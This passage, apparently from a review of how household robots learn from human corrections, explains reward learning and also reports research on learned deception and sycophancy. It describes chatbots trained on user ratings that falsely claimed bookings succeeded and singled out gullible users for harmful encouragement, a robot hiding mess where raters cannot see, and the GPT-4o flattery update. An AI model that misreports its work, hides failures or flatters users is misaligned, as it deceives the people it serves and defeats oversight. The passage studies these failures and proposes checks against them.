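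They also derived a more careful test. For each feature, the robot would work out how its best path would change if only that feature's weight changed, then pick the feature whose predicted effects best match the push. Suppose Ana sits so low beside the table that every lower path also passes nearer to her. Someone who wanted to change only the height might then produce exactly those changes of 0.6 and 0.3. This is hard to calculate while someone is pushing, so the working version assumes that each weight affects only its own feature, which reduces the test to finding the largest change.

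Twelve people then taught a real arm under both rules. The arm carried a cup to a table, and its reward covered the length of the path, the height above the table and the angle of the cup. When the weights for height and angle were both wrong at the start, one-at-a-time learning ended with more accurate weights. When only the height weight was wrong, one-at-a-time learning did better at leaving the angle weight alone, but all-at-once learning ended with a more accurate height weight. A likely reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and only all-at-once learning learned anything about height from those pushes.

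In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. It did not save them a significant amount of time or force. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for and told them which rule the arm was using, help that a household won't get. Eleven of the twelve participants also had a technical background. Even so, one-at-a-time learning looks like the better default for a robot that already does most things acceptably. If the robot doesn't learn a correction, Ana notices on the next trip, but she may not notice for days that a correction has made another behaviour worse.

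### Corrections about something the robot cannot measure

Both rules assume that the reward has a term for whatever Ana cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when that term is missing. In one case, a person twists the robot's hand to keep a mug upright, but the reward has a term only for the distance to the table.

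Nobody can twist a robot's hand without also moving it up or down a little. If Ana's first twist lowers the mug and raises "near table" by 0.4, the robot gains a preference of 0.20 for low paths. If her next twist lifts the mug by the same amount, the preference disappears. In the example from Bobu and colleagues, the robot learned a false preference about height, its path began to oscillate, and it learned nothing about the angle.

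A maker could look for this pattern in its logs without knowing what Ana wanted. Bobu and colleagues add up all the changes in a weight over time, because a large total suggests that the learning is going back and forth. A weight that goes from 0 to 0.20, back to 0 and up to 0.20 again has changed by a total of 0.60 but ended only 0.20 from where it began. If that happens whenever Ana corrects the robot, she is probably correcting something the reward has no term for.

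Their remedy is to trust a correction less when no known feature explains it. After a push, the software works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

confidence = constant ÷ (effort of the real push − effort of the gentlest equivalent push)

Suppose the constant is 1 and Ana presses the arm straight down with an effort of 10, when the gentlest push that would change the height as much takes 9. The confidence is 1 ÷ (10 − 9), or 1. If she instead spends an effort of 10 on twisting the mug, most of it goes into something that the robot's features do not capture. A light tap with an effort of 1 would have changed the height just as much, so the confidence is 1 ÷ (10 − 1), or about 0.11.

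The software then converts this figure into a trust factor between 0 and 1, using earlier pushes for which the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct. The factor scales the update:

new weight = old weight + α × trust × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

With a trust of 0.1, the twist that would have added 0.20 to the weight for "near table" adds only 0.02.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people and four tasks. When the reward included the feature that people were correcting, the method did about as well as ordinary learning. When the feature was missing, the method followed the desired behaviour significantly more closely than ordinary learning did, and participants reported less unintended learning. But they did not report that the robot understood or completed the task better. The method stops Ana's twist from spoiling the height, but it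 does not teach the robot to keep the mug upright, so she will have to twist it again on the next trip.

The software can also be confident and wrong. In a related test, twelve people guided the arm by hand to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the reward had no term for that. Some of their paths also stayed well away from a laptop, and the reward did have a term for distance from the laptop. The software inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence fell when it used all twelve people's paths together, because others had not avoided the laptop. Ana might have to correct the robot in several different situations before it could tell the two explanations apart.

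Adding more features does not necessarily help, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that fits a correction by accident. Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their approach. This limitation matters for a robot such as NEO, whose neural network may have no short list of features and could fit a single push in many ways.

The calculation also assumes that people push efficiently. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot distinguish a feature missing from the robot's model from a wrong assumption about how people behave. If the grandmother's hands are unsteady, a push clearly meant to correct height may look inefficient, and the robot will then learn less from her than from Ana.

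Low confidence is most useful as a reason to ask. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one working alone near a person could ignore the correction and carry on. In a home, if the robot ignores a correction without saying so, Ana will assume that she pushed too gently and push harder. If the robot asked "Was that about the height?", she could answer in a second.

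### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Some preferences are hard to convey by moving the robot's arm. If Ana wants cups kept away from the laptop on the table, she cares about the distance between two objects, which doesn't change when she pushes an empty gripper. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until that movement becomes acceptable. The arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, so only the object that moved can explain why the movement is now acceptable.

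Their system, FERRET, learns from a series of such scenes, ordered from bad to good. It builds on FERL, an earlier method that learns a missing feature when a person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to far away from it. Ngui and colleagues use a virtual robot and virtual objects in extended reality, so a person can show what is wrong without holding a real arm over a real laptop.

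In the most relevant test, a cup stood next to a laptop and the robot had to learn to avoid only the laptop. When the lessons involved moving the robot away from both, none of the models could identify the laptop as the object to avoid, and all of them learned to avoid the area where the two had stood. When the lessons involved moving the laptop, one version of FERRET learned something close to the right rule, using measurements the designers had chosen, such as each object's distance from the gripper. Two versions that learned their own measurements avoided too wide an area, and FERL could not connect the lesson to the laptop.

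The researchers made all the lessons themselves and have not yet tested the system with users. They also entered by hand whether each object was open, fragile or hot, which a home robot would have to work out from camera images. The method also depends on the person editing a scene deliberately, but people at home move things for many reasons. If Ana moves the blue cup to wipe under it, a robot that treated every moved object as a correction would learn a rule from her cleaning. A separate teaching mode, perhaps on the owner's phone, would avoid that if the household were willing to use it.

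### When people step in

All these methods start from the moment someone intervenes, and many assume that people intervene when the robot is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times and could grab it at any time. Half supervised a good robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without help, and half a poor one, which would have succeeded in 25%. The researchers told everyone that the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan, so each group saw the intended level of performance.

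The researchers expected people to trust the good robot and give it more leeway, but they found the opposite. People needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. They failed to correct 2.8% of the attempts in which the good robot was about to make a mistake, compared with 11.3% for the poor robot. Per person, that is about five needless corrections in 48 attempts that would have succeeded with the good robot, and about five missed mistakes out of 48 with the poor one.

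People also stepped in earlier with the good robot. When the arm took the shortest path, people corrected the good robot with 14% of the path remaining on average, and the poor robot with 5% remaining. When the arm exaggerated its movements to make its destination obvious, the figures were 16% and 4%. The researchers suggest that people expect a lot of a good robot and react to the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This fits the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which people judged the same step more harshly after they had seen good behaviour.

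Each combination of robot quality and movement style had only ten people. The timing analysis also treats every correction as independent, although many came from the same person, so the timing differences are less certain than the very low p-values suggest. The number of needless corrections varied widely between people, and a few nervous supervisors may have made many of them.

So the meaning of Ana and Ben's corrections changes as the robot improves. In the first weeks, they may let mistakes pass because they expect them, and a robot that counts silence as approval will learn those mistakes. Months later, Ana may grab the arm because it took an unusual route to the right shelf. Wang and colleagues consider a needless correction less harmful than a missed one, because the person still guides the robot towards the right result. Ana's correction would still lead the arm to the right shelf,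 but all-at-once learning would also treat the unusual route as a fault, even if the robot had taken it to avoid the child.

Force is not a reliable guide to the quality of a correction either. Corrections made with greater effort tended to be more precise in this experiment, but the relationship was weak. So making the robot learn more from forceful corrections would be as unfair to the grandmother as making it learn more from loud ones.

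### A takeover as a comparison

The simplest way to use a recorded takeover is to copy it, but Ana may be improvising. If she takes control when the arm is about to hit a glass, she might swing the arm up, over the tap and down into the sink. She only needed to miss the glass, but a robot that copied her would go over the tap every evening. A maker that pools such recordings from many homes would have to filter them before training.

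Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, draws a more modest conclusion from the same event. The person's path was better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily the best one. The software learns a value for each situation, meaning an estimate of how good it looks to the person, and adjusts these values to agree with comparisons of this kind:

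probability that A is better than B = Θ((value of A − value of B) ÷ σ)

Here Θ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and σ (sigma) allows for inconsistent judgements. The probability is 50% if A and B have the same value, and about 84% if A's value is higher by σ. Training raises the values of the situations that people preferred and lowers the others until the comparisons in the data become likely.

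The moments before the correction also supply comparisons, and Wang tests two ideas about them. The first is that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse until the person corrected it, so each moment was better than the next. The second is that the robot did well at first, reached a peak and then went wrong, so only the moments after the peak count as a decline. Nobody records when the peak occurred, so the software alternates between estimating its timing and adjusting the values to fit.

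Both ideas can go wrong in a kitchen. Suppose the gripper is 40 cm from the glass, then 30, then 20, and Ana takes over. The software can learn that getting close to the glass is bad. But the gripper was also moving away from the fridge and towards the window, so the software can also learn from the same comparisons to stay near the fridge. The peak helps if the robot changed direction, but not if it moved in a straight line. Nothing had got worse if Ana took over only because she needed the sink.

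Wang tested these ideas on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparisons between the corrected path and the original plan were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while comparisons from before the intervention were good for predicting when someone would step in. Using both kinds of comparison worked well for both purposes, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. These tests are indirect, because nobody can observe how a person values each moment. The goals were also only positions in a 40 by 60 cm area, so the result applies more to where Ana wants a cup than to whether the grandmother has finished with it.

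Needless corrections are a problem for this approach too. If the robot was about to put the glass in the right place when Ana grabbed it, her path still counts as better than the robot's plan in the comparison. A maker could check for this by running the original plan to the end in simulation. If the glass arrives safely, the software could drop the comparison or give it less weight.

### Spoken corrections

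The method of Losey and colleagues cannot learn "slower" from a push, because it changes the shape of a path but not its timing. Ana can easily say "slower" instead. A spoken correction also identifies which feature to change, which a push doesn't. "Lower" refers to height and not to the distance from her chair, though it doesn't specify how much lower.

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system that uses such remarks to change the policy itself. The person stops the robot and says what it should have done, for example "move closer to the rack". A large language model then chooses the movement that best fits the remark from a set of possible movements. OLAF replaces the mistaken movement in the recording with the chosen one and retrains the policy on the amended recording. The retraining is meant to keep the robot from repeating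 the mistake, as it would if it only obeyed the remark once. People often don't say how long the new behaviour should last or in which rooms it should apply.

In a spoken correction, the person doesn't demonstrate the movement, so what the robot learns depends on which movement the language model chooses. Suppose the robot is holding a wet glass over the dishwasher and Ana says "closer". She means closer to the rack, so that the glass doesn't drop far, but the software may choose a movement towards her and then store it as an example of what the robot should have done. To catch the mistake, the robot could say "closer to the rack?" or make the new movement once, slowly, and wait for her approval before training on it.

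Combining speech and touch can also make up for the weaknesses of each. When Ana pulls the arm towards her and it sinks, one-at-a-time learning picks height because height changed most. If she says "closer to me" as she pulls, the software can pick "near person" instead and use the pull to judge the amount. With α at 0.5, the weight for "near person" rises to 0.15 and the weight for "near table" stays at 0. This works only if the reward has a term for what she names.

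## When the robot learns to look good instead of doing the job

Ana pushes the robot and comments on its movements while she is watching them. But when people rate a finished chore, they usually judge only the part of the result they can see. So a robot can learn to hide a mess even if every rating is honest and the software matches it to the right chore.

Suppose Ben comes home hungry and wants the counter free. The robot can put everything where it belongs, which takes ten minutes, or push it all into the nearest cupboard, which takes two. Ben waits in the next room and then looks only at the counter. He gives a clear counter 10 points and takes off half a point for each minute he waited:

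putting everything away: 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5

using the cupboard: 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9

These ratings teach the robot to use the cupboard. If Ben opens the cupboard before rating and takes off 8 points for the raw chicken among the clean plates, the score for using it drops from 9 to 1. Putting everything away still scores 5, so it now ranks higher.

Ben doesn't need to check the cupboard every evening. If he opens it on a fraction q of evenings, using the cupboard earns the robot 9 − 8q points on average, which is less than 5 once q exceeds one half. If finding the chicken annoyed him enough to take off 20 points instead of 8, he would only need to look slightly more often than one evening in five. The way COACH interprets praise avoids positive circuits, but it doesn't help here, because a counter cleared in two minutes really does look better to Ben than one cleared in ten.

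### What the rater believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare examples of behaviour, software learns a reward that predicts their choices, and further training increases that reward. In the model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened and judges the behaviour using a belief about the rest. The software learns the reward as if the evaluator had seen everything, so training increases how good the behaviour looks.

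Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They then compare the policy that ratings produce with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
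- Overjustification means that the policy reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower true value.

If Ben's rating after opening the cupboard is the true value, using the cupboard looks worth 9 but is worth only 1, so Ben overestimates it by 8. Putting everything away both looks and is worth 5. A robot that switches to the cupboard therefore shows deceptive inflation. Behaviour that misleads Ben and earns a better rating meets the definition, whether or not the robot intends anything.

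Overjustification is less obvious. Suppose a clean dishwasher filter is worth 10 to Ben, but he can't see whether the robot has cleaned it. He thinks there is a 40% chance that it has, so he rates the job at 4. If the robot carries the dripping filter to the sofa to show him, he knows it is clean but takes off 3 for the interruption and the wet floor, so he rates the job at 7. The robot gets a higher rating for showing him the filter, although cleaning it quietly was worth 10 to him. Lang and colleagues compare this with a PhD student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

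More trust doesn't solve the problem. If Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that the filter is clean, he gives an 8 whether or not the robot has cleaned it. If the robot is also penalised even slightly for time, it learns to skip the job.

Lang and colleagues prove that the top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both whenever the truly best policy does not get the best ratings. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The result holds even for accidents that the robot could not have prevented. If a cracked glass breaks in its gripper, the robot can still get a better rating by sweeping the pieces behind the bin.

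### A reward that follows the wrong measure

A rater who sees everything can still end up with a badly trained robot, because the software may learn a reward that only resembles what the rater wants. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with simulated robot arms, including one that had to feed a person with a spoon and one that had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program used a known "true" reward to pick the better attempt in each pair. From 52,326 such comparisons, the software learned its own reward, which ranked the better attempt higher in 97.6% of new feeding pairs and 92.8% of new scratching pairs.

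The robots trained on these learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward. The feeding robot succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99%, and the scratching robot in 1.3%, compared with 97%.

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The software should have learned to reward a smaller distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to reward a smaller value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. If the reward is that difference in centimetres with the sign reversed, a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth scores −20, a spoon at the mouth scores 0, and a spoon 10 cm past the mouth scores +10. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and sometimes behind it. The accuracy test didn't reveal this because its examples came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data.

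When the learned reward had no data on the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell to 4%. With the true reward, a robot that also had no data on the food succeeded 99% of the time, so the software needed that information to learn the right reward even though the robot could do the job without it. Random mistakes in one comparison in ten also seriously harmed the robot's performance, again without much effect on the accuracy test.

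Tien and colleagues tried more data and larger networks for the scratching task, but neither solved the problem. Performance improved much more when they added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. A kitchen robot might similarly learn that Ana is happy when no objects are visible on the counter. That is true on the evenings when it puts everything away properly, but the robot could also clear the counter by putting everything in the cupboard or throwing the blue cup in the bin. The maker would need to add a feature that records whether each object is in its place.

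These were simulations with artificial preferences, so they show that the fault can happen with clean data, but not how often it would happen in a home. They still give a maker good reason to distrust a learned reward that predicts owners' ratings with 97% accuracy until the maker has watched how a robot trained on it behaves.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

A robot that talks can also earn a good rating by saying a job is done. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The work involved only text, and other language models played the users.

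In one task, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through. In other conversations it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if it had not tried to book yet.

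The other three tasks covered emotional support, advice about risky decisions and political questions. In the first, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In the second, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and in the third, to agree strongly with extreme views. Before training, it had behaved acceptably in almost all cases outside the advice task, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

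In the emotional-support task, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. Those descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible, but the same effect appeared without that hint. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

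A robot that recognises faces could learn the same kind of split. Suppose Ana opens the cupboard on 80% of evenings and Ben on 10%, and both rate as Ben did above. Using the cupboard then gets an average rating of 2.6 from Ana and 8.2 from Ben, while putting everything away gets 5 from either of them. To get the highest ratings, the robot would clean properly for Ana and use the cupboard for Ben. If Ana tests the robot because Ben's plates keep disappearing, she will find nothing wrong.

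The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support task but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling. The filtering model was good at spotting open encouragement of violence but much worse at spotting a tactful suggestion to stay at home.

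The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the advice task unrealistic. They saw no greater harm from training over longer conversations, which they attribute to unstable training. The booking task needs the fewest assumptions, because any user who can't see an error will rate a false success as a real one.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense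 of accuracy or good advice.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no serious problem with the update. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though many of their concerns were about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings rather than the testers' impressions and released the update.

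The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also acknowledged that the A/B test lacked the right signals to detect the problem. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model had learned to please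 them.

OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs ratings did. A Meta experiment isolates that kind of signal better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how heavily training weighted the predicted chance of a user reacting with a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a high weight by 28%. Measured separately, helpfulness and safety both declined, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

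Users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on only about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. They rarely put one on a refusal, so the software learned to give refusals lower scores even when refusing was right, and the team's attempt to filter out such cases barely helped. This is a serious problem for a household robot. When Ana is in a hurry and the robot refuses to carry a pan of hot oil past the child's chair, she won't give it a thumbs-up. Training on enough refusals like that would teach the robot to carry the oil.

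### How much ratings are to blame

Three studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings cause less flattery than many people assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open language models at each stage of their training. Before the models were trained on people's preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

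*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviours. The first is leaning towards a claim in the user's question, such as "I think the answer is B", which models do even before anyone has trained them to be assistants. The second is abandoning a correct answer because the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which arises mostly in later training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models often gave up correct answers even at the earliest stage. The users in Yang and colleagues' tests argued back with reasons and citations, while those in Yao and colleagues' tests only objected, which may explain the difference.

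The ratings favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that difference was legitimate, because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another, so the result depends a lot on who gives the ratings and what question they are answering.

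Even a weak preference can have a strong effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Suppose the robot uses the cupboard on 5 evenings out of 100, and 4 of those are among the 10 evenings Ben rates highest. The cupboard is then overrepresented among the best-rated evenings, at 40% compared with 5% overall, so training towards those evenings makes the robot use it more often.

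A maker could not solve this problem just by removing the thumbs-up button. If the robot speaks through a language model, the model may tend to agree with users from the start, and information about the household could make this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. So when Ben asks "You've cleaned the filter, haven't you?", a "yes" from the robot is weak evidence that the filter is clean.

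A maker also can't expect customers to complain. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a *Science* study of 2,405 people, in which participants preferred the sycophantic models even though talking to one made them less willing to apologise after a conflict. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* adds that a more neutral tone made no difference, because the effect came from what the chatbot told people about their actions. Giving the robot a less cheerful voice would probably not help much either.

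### What carries over to a kitchen

A robot has an advantage over a chatbot here because most of its work leaves physical results. Ana will see or smell the chicken in the cupboard in a day or two, but advice about a marriage leaves nothing physical to check. Ana's anger is also feedback, but it comes after Ben has given the robot two nines, and the delay makes credit assignment hard.

Some failures leave no visible sign. If the robot wipes the chopping board with the cloth it used for raw chicken, the board still looks clean. If it leaves the leftovers out for four hours and puts them in the fridge just before Ben gets home, he sees nothing wrong. Faults that people can't see are therefore the most likely to persist, including some that make people ill.

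One robot in one home would also learn such habits slowly. Williams and colleagues wrote 12,800 starting situations for the booking task alone, and a robot that gets one rating an evening would need 35 years to collect that many ratings. It may need far fewer, but it has to push something into a cupboard, by accident or by copying an operator in a hurry, before a rating can reward that behaviour. A maker that combines ratings from 10,000 homes would have 12,800 in two evenings, so this failure looks more likely in a model trained on the whole fleet's ratings than in one trained on a single robot's.

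None of these studies tested a real robot with human raters. But Ben's case requires only a robot that learns from ratings and a rater who sees just part of its work, and a home where a robot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will have both.

### Checking the job as well as the rating

In principle, software could correct for what Ben can't see. Lang and colleagues gave their software an exact description of what a simulated evaluator believed, and it found the best policy in three of four tests in which ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, the ratings contained too little information to identify the right behaviour. The robot's maker would also have to know what Ben assumes when he sees a clear counter, and Ana and the grandmother make different assumptions.

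Asking for the rating later is simpler. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models responded to customers' requirements for products. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell, and the models made false claims, such as that a product had 8K resolution. When the ratings came after a simulation of what happened next, the real benefit rose and the models admitted when a product did not meet the requirements. In a home, the app could ask about last night's kitchen at breakfast, after Ana has looked for a clean pan. But people forget, and many won't answer. Like praise at the end of a task, a rating that late can apply only to the whole chore.

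The app could also show Ben pictures of the cupboards, the fridge and the bin before he rates the result. Looking through them takes time, and it means storing photographs of his home on a phone or a server. It can also lead to overjustification, if the robot starts arranging shelves for the camera. The maker should fix the list of views in advance, because a robot that chooses the angle can learn to choose one that hides the pile.

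Full checks on a few random evenings would take less effort. The app could ask Ben to open the cupboards on one evening in ten, and the robot would learn only from those evenings. Hiding things in the cupboard would then score 1 and putting everything away would score 5, just as if he had looked every time. The robot must not be able to predict which evenings count. This leaves about three ratings a month from each home, so learning becomes ten times slower. But the maker can also ask Ben for a rating both before and after he looks. The average drop between the two estimates how much he overrates the robot, and a growing drop is an early sign that it is learning to hide things.

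Sensors can do some of the checking without Ben. The robot could list the objects on the counter at the start and record where each one ends up, so that a plate in the wrong cupboard counts as unfinished work even if the counter looks clear. For the leftovers, it would have to record when they came out as well as where they went. Such a list plays the same role as the feature for a successful scratch in Tien and colleagues' experiment. It covers only what the designers thought of, and the robot will sometimes lose track of a spoon. Tracking may also require cameras where the household doesn't want them. The checking program should be separate from the policy and should not learn from ratings, or it may learn to overlook the same things as Ben.

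Spoken reports need the same separation. If the dishwasher stops with an error, the status in the robot's message should come directly from the dishwasher, because a language model trained on Ben's reactions may have learned to leave the error out.

Finally, the maker can ask separately whether the job is done and whether Ben is pleased. Keeping two scores is not enough if the software then trades one off against the other. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness, safety and hearts separate rewards, and putting more weight on hearts still reduced helpfulness. As with the child's praise, the safer rule is to count "pleased" only when the check shows that the job is done, and then to use it only for choices such as speed, noise and the order of the work. Then the robot gets no reward for the cupboard, however happy Ben is with the counter. The drawbacks are that the household has to answer an extra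 question and Ben sometimes has to wait ten minutes for his sandwich.

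## Deciding how widely a correction applies, and how to undo it

The robot takes a hot pan off the stove and sets it on the wooden counter, and Ana says "don't put that there". She may mean only this pan while it's hot, all pans, or anything on that counter ever. The robot has to move the pan in any case, but the next day it needs to know which she meant to decide whether a cold pan or Ben's shopping can go there.

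The scope of a lesson is the set of objects, rooms, people and times the robot applies it to. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal software agents, defines a preference as a setting for a particular user, context, aspect of behaviour and point in time. Ana stated the setting but not the context or how long it lasts, so the software has to fill those in.

If the software makes the scope too wide, the robot avoids the counter altogether and leaves Ben's shopping on the floor. Ben can't explain this new habit because he wasn't in the room when Ana mentioned the pan. If the scope is too narrow, the robot puts tomorrow's hot pan in the same place, and Ana has to repeat herself every evening. She at least notices this error immediately, but she may get tired of correcting the robot and start moving the pans herself. Software that counts silence as approval will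 then learn that hot pans belong on the wood.

### What the words leave open

Even a complete sentence can describe two different rules. In a simulation from *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021), a program builds a tower of coloured blocks and a teacher says "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". This could mean that every red block must stand on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The program starts with a 10% belief in each possible rule, updates it after every correction or silence, and follows a rule once its belief in that rule exceeds 50%. If it doesn't know the colours well enough to tell which rule it broke, it asks "is the top block red?", and either answer tells it. A household robot could similarly ask Ana "Is it because the pan is hot?", which is easier to answer than a question about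 rules.

A short correction such as "do it gently" leaves out the object, and naming the object seems to help a program learn when the correction applies. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023), a program had to learn which situations call for which kind of movement. It made an average of 5 mistakes in 100 situations when the teacher always named the situation, as in "wipe almonds gently", and 11 when the teacher left it out about half the time. The second set of situations was probably harder, because a program that moved at random made 31 mistakes in it, compared with 16 in the first. It is fairer to compare each result with a program that learned only from "yes" and "no". Full corrections led to half as many mistakes as that program made, and the mixture led to about a third fewer. However, the task was abstract and each experiment had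 only five trials.

### When to ask

Suppose the software gives a probability of 0.5 to "this hot pan now", 0.3 to "all pans" and 0.2 to "anything on that counter". Acting on the wrong scope costs 4, in whatever units measure the household's annoyance, and asking a question costs 1. The average cost of going with the best guess is the probability that it is wrong times the cost of being wrong:

leading scope at 0.5: (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2

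leading scope at 0.8: (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

In the first case the robot should ask, because asking has a better expected outcome than guessing. In the second, asking is no longer worth it. The two options are equally good when the most likely scope has a probability of 0.75.

This calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If the software reports 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss from guessing is 1.6 and the robot should have asked. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) mentions KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's planner should ask for help. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for asking by checking the software's confidence against earlier cases with known answers. To use it for scope, a maker would need a collection of corrections whose speakers had explained what they meant.

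The two kinds of mistake are also rarely equally bad. Suppose a scope that is too narrow has a penalty of 1.5, because Ana just says it again, and one that is too wide has a penalty of 6. Guessing "this hot pan now" then has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the robot can take the narrow reading without asking, even though it is only 50% sure. If the object is instead a knife within the child's reach, a scope that is too narrow might have a penalty of 20 and one that is too wide only 2. With the same probabilities, the expected penalty is 10 for the narrowest reading, 5 for the middle one and 1.6 for the widest. Asking has the lowest penalty, at 1, but the robot should keep everything off that spot until somebody answers.

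A question is more disruptive when Ana is draining pasta than when she is sitting down, and probably even more so if it is the fourth that evening. So the robot could move the pan, act on a provisional guess about how widely the correction applies, and ask her later, in the app or after dinner, though by then she may need reminding which pan it was.

### Inferring a rule from a few examples

A robot can also learn a correction's scope from several examples. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a few examples of where a person puts things, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarised these as a rule that "light-colored clothes" go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and used the rule to place new objects.

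In 96 written test scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects when it first wrote a general rule from the examples, compared with 78.5% when it went straight from the examples to the new objects. With a rule written by a person, it reached 97.5%. An older model was more likely to write rules that were too narrow, listing the individual objects it had seen, so it placed 84.1% of those objects correctly but only 75.7% of new ones. A real robot using the method put 85.0% of objects in the right place.

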